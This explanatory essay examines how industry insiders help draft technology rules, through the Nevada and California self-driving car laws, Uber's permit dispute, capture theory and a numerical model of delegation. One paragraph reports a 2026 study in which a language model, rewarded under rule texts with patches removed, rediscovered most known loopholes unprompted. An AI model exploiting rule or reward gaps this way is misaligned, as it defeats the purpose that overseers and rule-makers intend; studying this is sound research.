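# When the technical experts who draft AI rules also build the systems they regulate

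## Who writes technical rules, and what counts as a loophole

Nevada became the first American state to regulate self-driving cars in 2011, and California followed in 2012. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, had hired a lobbyist to help write and pass both laws, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *The Wild West Era of Autonomous Vehicles is Over* (2017). By December 2016 he was running Uber's self-driving programme, and he deployed its cars in San Francisco without a California testing permit. The permit law covers cars that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". He argued in Uber's *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the law did not apply to Uber's cars because a person had to monitor them at all times. He denied trying "to exploit some loophole in the law".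 State officials rejected his reading, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which did not require a permit.

Legislators and agencies that regulate a complex technology often take wording from the people who build it, because the builders know far more about it than officials do, an imbalance economists call information asymmetry. An insider drafter is a person or firm that supplies wording for a rule and also builds, sells or operates what the rule covers, as Google did in both states. Critics fear that insiders' wording will contain gaps that the insiders later use.

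### How outside wording gets into a rule

The most visible route is the model bill, ready-made text that a company, trade association or think tank offers to legislators, often in several states at once. In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, and two newspapers reported that over eight years state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 had become law. Not all of these bills came from insiders, since some came from think tanks, which sell no regulated product. In AI, McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that technology companies were trying to word chatbot safety rules to exempt some of their key products. A month later, an AI bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leaked. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks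 backlash*, described the company, which has a reputation for promoting safety, as on the defensive. Enacted laws can also serve as models. For example, parts of Tennessee's 2016 self-driving law repeat California's text word for word.

After a legislature passes a statute in general terms, an agency publishes a draft of the detailed regulation, and anyone may comment before the agency settles the final text. Small wording changes at this stage can affect who falls under a rule. In its final rules for driverless cars, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (2018) replaced "monitoring the driving environment" in one definition with a phrase about "supervising" the technology's performance. To find out who wanted such a change, one has to read the comments. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, points out that consultations are open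 to every citizen but that few outside industry can match the detail of a company's submission.

Engineers on a standards committee agree on definitions and test methods for their field, and an agency then refers to these in its rules. The engineers may not think they are writing law. Under the California DMV's newer testing rules, a vehicle counts as autonomous if it is "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3, 4 or 5 of J3016, a scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International. The people who settled the line between Level 2 and Level 3 in the April 2021 edition of J3016 therefore helped decide who needs a California permit.

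A law can also require each company to write its own document and follow it, as California does with the safety frameworks of large AI developers. The company's wording then determines its legal duty.

### What counts as a loophole

A loophole is a gap in a rule's wording that lets someone do what the rule was meant to prevent without breaking it. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built an experiment on nearly the same idea, using 32 real sets of rules with documented loopholes that authorities had later patched, such as the American rule on share trading by company insiders. They removed the patches and, in a simulation, rewarded a language model for doing well under the old text, without asking it to look for loopholes. On average, the model rediscovered about 61% of the patched loopholes.

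A later patch is a sign that lawmakers saw a gap, though this test misses gaps that nobody has closed. The model in the experiment did not help draft the rules, and it found most of the gaps from the text, its score and a list of strategies already ruled out. So a firm that uses a gap may not have planted it.

The definition's weak point is the phrase "meant to prevent", because people disagree about what a law was for. The law professor Heather Field would drop the word "loophole" from tax debates. According to Leigh Osofsky's 2017 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Field thinks people mostly use the label to express dislike of an outcome. She wants critics to state their policy objection and name who is responsible, whether Congress, the tax authority, the courts or private parties.

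Katz (2010), in *A Theory of Loopholes*, disputes the usual account that loopholes exist because no text matches its purpose exactly. He argues that most have nothing to do with such mismatches, drawing on voting rules and Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of several options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Katz and Sandroni (2023), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic behind It*, proved that all reasonable legal systems are "extremely manipulable" by open schemes that involve no lie and no breach, and that anti-evasion rules can have only limited success. A gap in a law that industry helped write is therefore weak evidence that industry's involvement caused it, since a law that industry never touched would have gaps too. A better test is whether insiders' wording leaves more gaps, or gaps that benefit insiders more, than other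 people's wording would have.

People also use the word "loophole" for open exemptions and honest drafting mistakes, which are not loopholes. An open exemption is a choice that lawmakers made in plain sight. The Tax Foundation, an American tax policy group, gives the mortgage interest deduction as an example. It contrasts this with a true loophole, in which college sports teams sold season tickets in return for "mandatory donations" that looked like deductible gifts to charity. An honest drafting mistake has no intended beneficiary. The blog Don't Mess With Taxes summarised work by tax professors who distinguished "glitches" in the 2017 American tax legislation, which might help or hurt taxpayers haphazardly, from the "games" they expected tax planners to play.

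Rules can also fall behind technology. The Eno Center noted that, as of March 2017, regulators had not updated the federal vehicle safety standards for self-driving cars. Sometimes a firm breaks the rule. Otto, a truck company that Levandowski founded, filmed its truck driving itself on a Nevada highway after a state official had written that the company was not authorized to do so without a licence.

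The line between an exemption and a loophole can be unclear. California's statute excludes cars with driver aids. The text on LegiScan, a database of state legislation, lists aids from blind spot assistance to traffic jam assist and ends with "other similar systems". The exclusion is an openly stated exemption. If there was a loophole, it was in how broadly that final phrase could be read, since Uber could argue that a prototype with two engineers on board was one more driver aid.

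That clause is part of a scope definition, which decides which products, firms or events a rule covers. Scope definitions attract a lot of drafting effort because a narrow one takes a product out of every duty in the law at once. Self-assessment, by contrast, lets the regulated firm judge whether or how a rule applies to it. Von Knebel's example is Boeing, which lobbied over decades to be allowed to certify its own work. He argues that this contributed to the 737 MAX disasters because serious safety problems went undetected. Uber acted in San Francisco as if it also had permission to assess itself, but California's statute didn't grant it, so the DMV could overrule the company.

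### Strong and weak capture

Regulatory capture occurs when the making or enforcement of regulation is shifted away from the public's interest and towards the regulated industry's. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that the shift must be consistent or repeated, and must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They argue against the practice, which goes back to the economist George Stigler, of deducing a regulation's real purpose from its effects. They note, as does the economist Roger Noll, that every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone looking for winners will find some. A firm may gain from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because the rule serves both the public and the firm.

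They think anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could refute by argument, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that deliberate industry action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They admit that such a high standard may make them miss real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the airline business, is the American case that comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove.

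Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Strong capture does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the public still gains from the regulation, but less than it could have. Near the end of the same book, they write that weak capture affects most and perhaps all regulatory systems, and that they suspect strong capture is far less common.

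About twenty companies had registered their testing with California by the time Uber declined to. A permit law that covers twenty companies and misses one still does some good, so the sensible response is to fix the loophole. A weak rule is worse when it displaces stronger ones. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* described a June 2026 proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and bar states from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years. If the federal requirement achieved little, people in states with stricter laws might be better off without the bill.

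Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture," which includes loopholes that an industry pushes for. Capture can also make rules stricter. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that large AI developers will support strict rules whose costs fall mainly on smaller rivals, for instance through the way a law sorts developers into categories. Such a rule could benefit the firms that helped write it even if it had no loopholes.

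### Four questions for every case

A company's help in writing a rule does not show that it left itself a way out. For each case, one can ask separately who supplied the wording, what it leaves out, who relied on the gap, and what followed.

Drafts, emails and matching text can establish who supplied a rule's wording. National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes a tool that reporters can use to check whether language from one bill has appeared in other states. Access is much weaker evidence of authorship. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. The House draft of the same month would override them, which is suggestive, but the trip does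 not show who wrote the text. Even when someone is known to have written a provision, someone else may have made the final decision. In the Associated Press story *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (2014), the California bill's sponsor, Alex Padilla, insisted that his office made the decisions.

The evidence for what a statute leaves out is its stated purpose, its earlier drafts and any later correction, not anyone's motives. California's newer phrase "designed with the goal of" suggests that the 2012 wording missed cars that cannot yet drive themselves but whose makers intend them to.

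Firms seldom announce that they are relying on a gap in a rule, but Uber more or less did. Gizmodo quoted an email in which Levandowski told the DMV "We are not an AV" (autonomous vehicle). The firm that relies on a gap may not be the one that helped write the rule. Google helped with the wording that Uber relied on, and the link between them was Levandowski, an engineer who had changed employers.

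Finding out what a loophole led to requires records of accidents, enforcement and amendments, and some idea of what better wording would have changed. The DMV wrote to Uber on the day the San Francisco service launched. A gap that an agency challenges within hours does far less damage than one that keeps a product outside a law for a decade, even if both look equally bad in the text.

### What insiders bring

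The argument for letting builders draft the rules is that they know what an instrument can measure, what engineers can make, and which duties an inspector could check. Nevada's motor vehicle staff had several months and about $200,000 to write rules for self-driving cars, a technology that Google understood and they did not. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said that "very few people deeply understand" the technology. Von Knebel argues that AI regulators struggle to match private pay and that, once they fall behind, they cannot even ask firms the right questions. He considers isolation from industry no more workable than dependence on it.

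Insiders' knowledge can close gaps in rules as well as open them. California's list of driver aids spared thousands of ordinary cars from needing a testing permit, and writing it took some familiarity with cars. The J3016 levels give an official a more precise test than the phrase "active physical control or monitoring". Lawmakers who excluded insiders would still leave gaps, probably ones they didn't know about.

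The knowledge that makes insiders useful also makes their suggestions hard to check. Bruce Breslow, who ran Nevada's motor vehicle department at the time, credited Google's lawyer with suggestions that made the regulations far shorter and less onerous. The lawyer may have cut a protection or just needless paperwork, and Breslow's staff, who were new to the technology, would have had trouble telling which.

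## Why lawmakers let insiders draft, and what it costs them

To explain why lawmakers accept wording they cannot easily check, George Stigler started with what an industry wants from the state. Later writers looked instead at what lawmakers lack, which may be staff time or knowledge.

### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which firms lack, to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries would rather have barriers against competitors than cash, because cash would attract new firms to share it. American oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year or more. By his figures, refiners would have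 gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to split it with every newcomer.

Voters have little reason to stop this. A citizen votes rarely, on every issue at once, and loses little from any single quota that benefits an industry. The industry gains a lot from that quota, so it studies the matter closely and gives a political party votes and resources. A legislator who turns down ten large industries can expect all ten to support an opponent, while the people who benefit from the refusals barely notice. Few voters will read the definitions clause of a self-driving car law, so on this account an industry can easily get what it wants there.

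Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from railroads. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks competed mainly on short hauls) and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more. Road safety seems unlikely to explain that difference. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results. Stigler reported that more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

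Later economists kept the insight but softened the claim. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket, an online magazine from the University of Chicago, lists overclaiming as the original article's first weakness and cites the sentence about acquired regulation as the main example. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman arrived at a less absolute version, in which a rule can do good overall and still hurt competition. One example is the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer but whose compliance costs drove out many smaller banks.

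Stigler's theory explains barriers to entry better than it explains loopholes. He had in mind firms that want the rule, whereas a firm that uses a loophole wants the rule to apply to others. He also inferred that an industry had influenced a text if the text matched its interests, a method that Carpenter and Moss criticise.

### Drafting as free labour

In Stigler's account, legislators trade favours for support. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, doubted that lobbying usually works like this. The evidence that contributions buy votes was mixed, and the sums were oddly small. One study they discuss found that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill with about $180 of extra contributions. Lobbyists also spent most of their effort on legislators who already agreed with them, which is hard to explain if they were trying to change minds.

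Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly do free work for legislators. Influencing policy takes effort, and a legislator has little time, few staff and many issues she cares about, some more than others. A lobbyist specialises in one issue. It makes sense for the lobbyist to find a legislator who already shares the same goal and help her do more to advance it.

If a lobbyist supplies material for a speech a legislator had already decided to give, the legislator saves some time and may spend most of it on other issues. But Hall and Deardorff think lobbying is usually closer to a matching grant, where the recipient has to contribute in order to benefit. For example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, the legislator likes it, and she tells an assistant to drop other work and settle the details with the lobbyist. The office then spends more time on the lobbyist's issue and less on something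 else. A model bill works in much the same way, since the text is already written but the sponsor still has to get it through the legislature.

The theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those with productive offices, such as committee leaders, and leave opponents alone. It also predicts that public interest groups will get access even if they have no money to give, because they supply research. Hall and Miler applied the same idea to legislators who challenge an agency's decisions, so lobbyists' help can continue after a bill passes.

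This account doesn't require anyone to be corrupt. A sponsor can sincerely say that her office made the decisions, as Alex Padilla did about California's self-driving car law, because the lobbyist only helped her do what she wanted. Hall and Deardorff still see a problem, because groups that can afford specialists get more of a legislator's effort. Citizens are then less equally represented, even though no legislator has done anything wrong.

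Hall and Deardorff's theory assumes that a legislator can tell what a group wants. They argue that this is seldom difficult, since groups commit themselves in testimony, reports and press releases, and a lobbyist who lies can lose access for good. The argument is convincing about whether a company supports a bill, but less so about the details of a definition. A sponsor and a car company may both want self-driving cars on the road but disagree about which cars need a permit. Hall and Deardorff accept that allies' purposes can diverge in "the particulars of lawmaking", and that deception may then become a problem.

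### Asking for advice or handing over the pen

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who knows more and wants something different. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asked whether the decision-maker would do better to let the expert decide. A numerical example shows what a lawmaker and a firm could gain or lose from that choice.

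Suppose the right leniency of a rule is a number between 0 (very strict) and 1 (very lenient), with every value equally likely. The firm knows the number, but the lawmaker does not. The firm always wants the rule to be more lenient than is right by *b*, its bias. The lawmaker's loss is the square of the distance between the rule she gets and the right one, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad for her as a miss of 0.1.

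If the lawmaker writes the rule alone, her best guess is the midpoint, 0.5. Her loss is the average squared distance from the midpoint, which is *L*²/12 for a stretch of length *L*. Here *L* is 1, so her loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the firm drafts freely, it writes the rule it wants, which is always too lenient by its bias, *b*, so the loss is *b*². With a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.010, about an eighth of the loss without the firm. With a bias of 0.3, it is 0.090, which is worse than having no expert. The losses with and without the firm are equal at a bias of about 0.29.

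**The firm only gives advice.** Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the right number is 0.5, so the firm would like 0.6. If the lawmaker believed whatever figure she heard, the firm would say 0.6. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would say 0.7, so exact figures soon become uninformative. Crawford and Sobel showed that advice can stay informative only if it is vague, with the expert revealing just the range that contains the truth.

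With a bias of 0.1, the firm can credibly say whether the right number is below or above 0.3. The lawmaker then sets the rule at the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right number is 0.3, the firm wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both rules. It prefers the lower rule when the right number is below 0.3 and the higher rule when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. Each range has to be longer than the one before by 4*b*, here 0.4, so a third range would not fit between 0 and 1. The lawmaker's average loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or 0.031. With a bias of 0.3, the second range would have to be 1.2 longer than the first, but the whole scale is only 1 long. The advice then carries no information, and the loss returns to 0.083.

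**The firm drafts under a ceiling of 1 − *b*.** The lawmaker accepts only drafts up to that leniency. When the right number is below 1 − 2*b*, the firm gets what it wants and the lawmaker loses *b*². In the remaining range, of length 2*b*, the firm drafts at the ceiling. The ceiling is the middle of that range, so the average loss there is (2*b*)²/12, or *b*²/3. Weighting the two parts by their lengths gives an overall average loss of (1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3, or *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

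| Who writes the rule | Loss when *b* = 0.1 | Loss when *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmaker alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Lawmaker, after the firm's advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Firm, freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Firm, under a ceiling of 1 − *b* | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

Dessein finds that, in general, handing over the decision beats asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Otherwise, the lawmaker loses more from the information that goes missing in a suspicious conversation than from the firm's bias. The firm also prefers to draft. With a bias (*b*) of 0.1, it loses nothing if it writes the rule and 0.041 if it only advises, which is the lawmaker's loss of 0.031 plus *b*².

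Using the same set-up, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that neither more rounds of talk nor a neutral mediator who can only make recommendations can bring the lawmaker's loss below *b*(1 − *b*)/3. With a bias of 0.1, that minimum is 0.030, hardly better than the loss after a single round of advice. They also proved that the ceiling is the best rule for a lawmaker who can commit to one in advance, even if she may use a lottery.

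### Complications for the case for delegation

A legislature can't easily commit to accepting a firm's draft, because it has to vote on the result. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, replied that a veto does better if it discourages the expert from making poor proposals and such proposals are common enough. They may well be common enough in legislation, and a firm that expects a careful committee to read its draft has a reason to leave out the worst clauses.

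Unlike the choice in the example, a vote on a finished bill is only yes or no. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) found in *Accept or Reject?* that for such decisions, taking a slightly biased expert's advice has the same result as letting the expert decide, if the decision-maker has no information of her own. So a legislator who follows a firm's recommendation on a bill she cannot assess has in effect let the firm decide.

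The example also assumes that the firm's knowledge is fixed. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to find out. An expert who will make the decision researches what serves its own interests. An expert who has to persuade a decision-maker knows that she will discount self-serving research, so it may gather information that is equally useful to both. In those cases, advice works better than delegation. A company asked to justify a definition may therefore test things it would not have tested if it were only asked to write one.

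People are also more honest than the simplest version of the theory implies. In a laboratory experiment, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, assigned participants to be managers or workers. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them, the same project paid both people the most. In the fourth, one project paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, and another paid the manager 10 and the worker 120. The manager could either listen to the worker and then choose a project, or rule out some projects and let the worker choose from the rest.

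Managers who delegated ruled out more projects when a conflict of interest was more likely, as the theory predicts. But managers often made the decision themselves, and how closely their interests matched the workers' had no clear effect on whether they delegated. Workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when they conflicted, so their messages were more useful than the simplest theories predict. If insiders behave like these workers, most of what they tell a lawmaker about a technical bill will be accurate. The inaccuracies will be in the few clauses that affect their own products, and the lawmaker may not know which clauses those are.

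### What a loophole does to the model

The example assumes that the lawmaker can see how lenient a draft is and that she knows the firm's bias. A loophole undermines the first assumption because it makes a draft more lenient than it looks. Loopholes are also more likely to survive when she doesn't know the firm's bias.

A ceiling on leniency gives the firm a reason to hide what its draft does. Without a ceiling, it can write the leniency it wants in plain words. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and the lawmaker insists on a leniency of at most 0.7. The firm offers a definition that reads like 0.7 but exempts enough products to work like 0.9. If it can always do this, the ceiling has no effect and the lawmaker's loss returns to 0.090. She believes she has cut the loss to 0.054, but she would have done better to ignore the firm and guess.

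A lawmaker can also lose by misjudging the firm's bias. If she thinks the bias is 0.1, she will let the firm draft freely and expect to lose 0.010. If the bias is really 0.3, she loses 0.090, nine times as much. Had she imposed a ceiling of 0.9, which is right for a bias of 0.1, she would have lost 0.063. That is worse than the 0.054 she would have lost with the correct ceiling, but still better than writing the rule alone. So a ceiling can help even when the lawmaker has misjudged the firm, as long as she can tell whether a draft is under it.

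Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that Dessein's result assumes everyone knows the expert's bias. When the conflict of interest depends on facts that only the expert has, either advice or delegation can be better. Many technical definitions fit this description, because whether a company gains from a particular phrase depends on products it has not announced. Fear of being caught lying offers little protection either, since the open schemes that Katz and Sandroni studied involve no lie.

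### Gaps that nobody planned

No drafter can foresee every case. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026), an economics paper on delegation, starts from the fact that legislatures cannot write a budget rule for every future spending need, and trade agreements cannot set the right tariff for every market condition. Drafters of AI laws face the same limit. They can list only the cases they think of, and each extra clause takes time and creates new boundaries to argue about. Crawford and Sobel's model leaves this problem out because its expert always knows the right answer. Real engineers know more than legislators about today's products but may know little more about those of ten years from now.

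Insiders' gaps should still look different from outsiders'. In the example, the lawmaker who guesses 0.5 is too strict half the time and too lenient half the time, so her errors cancel on average. The firm that drafts freely makes smaller errors if its bias is small, but they all favour the firm. A long run of gaps that all benefit the drafter is therefore much better evidence of its influence than one such gap.

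Even that evidence needs careful interpretation. Firms complain about rules that are too strict, and lawmakers may correct them, but firms have good reason to keep quiet about rules that are too lenient. After some years, most of the errors left in a law written entirely by outsiders could be lenient ones, and the law might look as though industry had drafted it.

### Technology that changes quickly

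Fast change strengthens the case for letting insiders draft because it makes a lawmaker less certain about the right rule. If the right leniency could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, a lawmaker working alone would lose 0.33, four times as much as before. If she let a firm with a bias of 0.3 draft, she would still lose only 0.090, so a firm too biased to be useful in a settled field becomes well worth using in a fast-changing one.

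Suppose that after the law passes, the right leniency moves by 0.2, up or down with equal chance, while the text stays the same. This adds 0.04 to the loss whoever wrote the text. With a bias of 0.1, the loss from a firm's fixed draft is then 0.050, but it would stay at 0.010 if the firm could revise its draft as things changed. The theory therefore predicts that lawmakers in fast-moving fields will not only borrow firms' wording but also tend to let firms keep deciding, through self-assessment, company-written safety documents or standards that engineers update. These arrangements avoid the loss from an outdated text, but they let the firm's bias influence every revision.

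Choosing a ceiling also becomes harder. The ceiling of 1 − *b* is best when every value is equally likely, and Jia shows how much this result depends on that assumption. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the right leniency is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal chance. A lawmaker who permits only those two values gets the right rule every time, because the firm picks the one nearer to the leniency it prefers. The best ceiling, 0.9, lets the firm write 0.5 when 0.4 is right, and loses 0.005 on average.

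Jia then assumes that the lawmaker knows the average case but not how likely each case is, which seems realistic for a new technology. The best protection against the worst possibility is to draw the ceiling at random and announce it before the firm chooses, because no single pattern of cases can then defeat it. Jia concedes that legal limits are rarely set by lottery. The result about bias is easier to use. The more biased the expert, the lower the ceilings should generally be. But the lawmaker would need to know how far the firm's interests differ from the public's, and in a young industry the firm may not know that itself until it has decided what to sell.

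## Self-driving car laws in Nevada and California

In January 2011, Google's self-driving cars were years from reaching the public, and no state had a law about them. Prototypes had covered more than 100,000 miles in California with a safety driver behind the wheel. At a trade show in Las Vegas that month, Levandowski talked with David Goldwater, a former Nevada legislator who had become a lobbyist. According to *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars*, Goldwater advised Google to start in Nevada, which tends to regulate lightly, and to avoid California's harder politics. Google hired him. Levandowski seems to have acted on his own at first. In an interview quoted by the Eno Center for Transportation, he said he "got a little bit in trouble" because Google already had a team for such matters.

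Google asked for laws covering its self-driving cars, though companies rarely ask to be regulated. It feared that laws written after a bad accident would set the technology back by years. People disagreed about whether the cars were already legal. The Associated Press described them as almost certainly illegal. Calo (2011), in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, thought a car could lawfully drive itself if no law forbade it, and that Nevada's bill would remove any doubt. If Calo was right, Google was accepting a permit system it did not legally need in return for certainty.

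The Nevada bill passed before carmakers could influence it. Goldwater was also promoting a second measure, an exemption that would permit texting, according to a New York Times report quoted in a post at UMBC, a university in Maryland. The main bill changed in the legislature. The version Calo read made Nevada's transportation department responsible for authorising the cars. The enacted law gave that job to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), as Stinnesbeck explains in a research brief for the legislature. So even someone who found out who wrote the original bill would not know who wrote every word of the law.

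Google's influence was easier to see when the DMV wrote its detailed rules. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who attended a drafting session, saw Google, not the DMV, respond to the car industry's suggestions. "It wasn't always clear who was leading," he said.

In January 2012 Google met with Alex Padilla, a California state senator with an engineering degree, who agreed to sponsor a bill. He said Nevada's law helped him persuade colleagues, who did not want a flagship company moving jobs out of the state. Carmakers wanted the bill to protect them from liability when Google's equipment failed on one of their cars, but trial lawyers successfully lobbied to keep them liable. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill at Google's headquarters that September.

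### The two definitions

Nevada's 2011 law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and GPS coordinates to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". It defined artificial intelligence as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings".

California's 2012 law covers vehicles with technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". It excludes driver aids only if they cannot drive the car "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator".

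The important difference is that California's definition mentions "monitoring" and Nevada's 2011 definition does not. An engineer who sits in a car and watches the road is not intervening, so under Nevada's 2011 wording the car is still driving itself. Under California's wording, a company can argue that a car that needs watching lacks the required capability and is therefore not autonomous. Nevada's legislature revised its definition in 2013 to depend on "control or monitoring" as well, so by 2016 companies could make the same argument in both states.

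The word "capability" also matters because the law's coverage depends on what a car's technology could do without a person watching, not on what the car is doing on a given trip. The company testing the car knows much more about what the technology could do than the state does.

### Otto's truck and Uber's cars

Levandowski left Google in 2016 and founded Otto, which marked its launch by filming its truck in Nevada with nobody at the wheel and without a test licence. Licence applicants had to document 10,000 miles of autonomous testing and submit a safety plan and a plan for hiring and training test drivers. Jude Hurin, who oversaw autonomous vehicles at Nevada's DMV, had warned Otto before the filming. He wrote that every other company had obtained a licence before its media event, and that competitors would call to ask why Otto was allowed to do what they were not.

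After officials protested about the film, the company withdrew its claim that the truck had no human operator. It said an engineer had been in the cab, and that the truck was not self-driving because it needed him to monitor it.

Stanford CIS's *How Otto defied Nevada and scored a $680 million payout from Uber* quotes two law professors who doubted this defence. Ryan Calo questioned whether monitoring counts when the person is not in the driver's seat, since other companies testing such vehicles put someone behind the wheel. Smith said that if the autonomous vehicle law did not apply, ordinary traffic law would, and police could easily treat a large truck with nobody at the wheel as reckless driving. Avoiding the autonomous vehicle law would therefore help a company only if it could comply with ordinary traffic law.

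Uber bought Otto in August 2016 despite the episode. Reports at the time put the price at $680 million, though The Next Web says the real figure was closer to $220 million.

When Uber launched its San Francisco service that December, it used a stronger version of Otto's argument. Its cars had two engineers on board, so Smith's objection applied less to them. The wording of the statute also gave Uber some support, because it excludes systems that cannot drive without monitoring. A literal reader could conclude that a car that needs monitoring does not need a permit.

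Excluding cars that need human monitoring from the law would exempt almost every car under test, and testing permits would apply only to cars that no longer needed testing. California's statute itself requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be ready to take over. The twenty or so companies that had already registered were using safety drivers too. The DMV reads the law as covering technology built to do the driving even while a person monitors it, so the permit system applies to cars being tested.

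A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the cars' registrations. No court ruled on Uber's argument because the company left for Arizona. It then applied for a California permit and had received one by March 8, 2017. By then 27 companies were testing in the state.

In California, the gap in the definition kept Uber's cars outside the permit system for about a week. The fatal crash in Arizona was much worse, but it is harder to connect to the definition, because Arizona required no permit and Uber could have tested there however well California had worded its law. Uber abandoned its self-driving programme after the crash and a lawsuit over trade secrets, according to *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). In November 2026, Uber returned to the Bay Area to run driverless tests.

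### Who wrote "monitoring"?

The published accounts do not establish who wrote the disputed words. The Eno Center says that Google wrote some of the first state laws but does not say who wrote any particular clause. The Associated Press described test rides, meetings and a bill that Google supported, but not a draft containing Google's definitions.

The closest thing to testimony comes from Howard Posner, who analysed the California bill for a state assembly committee. He objected that it would eventually let cars operate with no one inside, and argued that lawmakers should wait until the technology was ready. He was told that Padilla did not want to change it, "which in my mind meant Google was not willing to do that." Posner was inferring Google's position, and the dispute was about a different clause. Padilla said his office had the final say.

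The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group critical of Google, drew on emails and government records for *Google Enlisted Obama Officials to Lobby States on Driverless Cars*. In early 2012, Levandowski wrote to federal road safety officials about bills in Hawaii, Florida, Oklahoma and Arizona, and offered them names of people to talk to in Florida. The emails show that Google was working on legislation in several states at once, but not who drafted California's definition. The group also reports that Google opposed California's requirement for a steering wheel, pedals and a licensed driver, so the company did not get everything it wanted there.

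Google may not have wanted the gap. It was trying to build a car that needed no driver, which would fall under either state's definition. Carmakers had a more obvious interest in the exclusion for driver aids, because they were already selling cars with those features. Federal guidance of May 2013 also urged states not to affect "current vehicle technology" by accident. None of this proves that carmakers wrote the clause, but Google is not the only plausible source.

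Levandowski knew the law unusually well. The Eno Center suggests that helping to shape it gave him the idea that Uber could avoid the permit. That is plausible, but it would mean only that he learned where the law was weak. It would not show that he had weakened it, and in 2012 he worked for a company that wanted its cars to be covered. Successive drafts of the bill, committee analyses and the sponsor's correspondence would best show who added "monitoring" and when.

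### From "monitoring" to Level 2

The Eno Center does not list the passages that Tennessee copied from California's law, so it is unclear whether they include the definition. A state that copies the definition also copies its ambiguities, but not the California DMV's interpretation, so an argument that failed in San Francisco could be tried again elsewhere.

California's regulators now rely on the J3016 levels, which are written by SAE committees that include engineers from carmakers and their suppliers. At Level 1, the software helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it helps with both, but the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within defined places and conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

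The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 still depends on who must watch the road, which is a person up to Level 2 and the system from Level 3. J3016 defines this boundary more precisely, but it does not measure which side a car is on. A feature's level reflects what its manufacturer designed it to do, so the levels are partly self-assessed. A company that says its system needs constant supervision has largely placed it at Level 2.

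The table compares how four definitions treat a prototype that drives itself while an engineer watches.

| Text | Words that decide | Is the prototype covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada statute, 2011 | "without the active intervention of a human operator" | Yes, if watching is not intervening |
| California statute, 2012 | "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator" | Uber said no, the DMV said yes |
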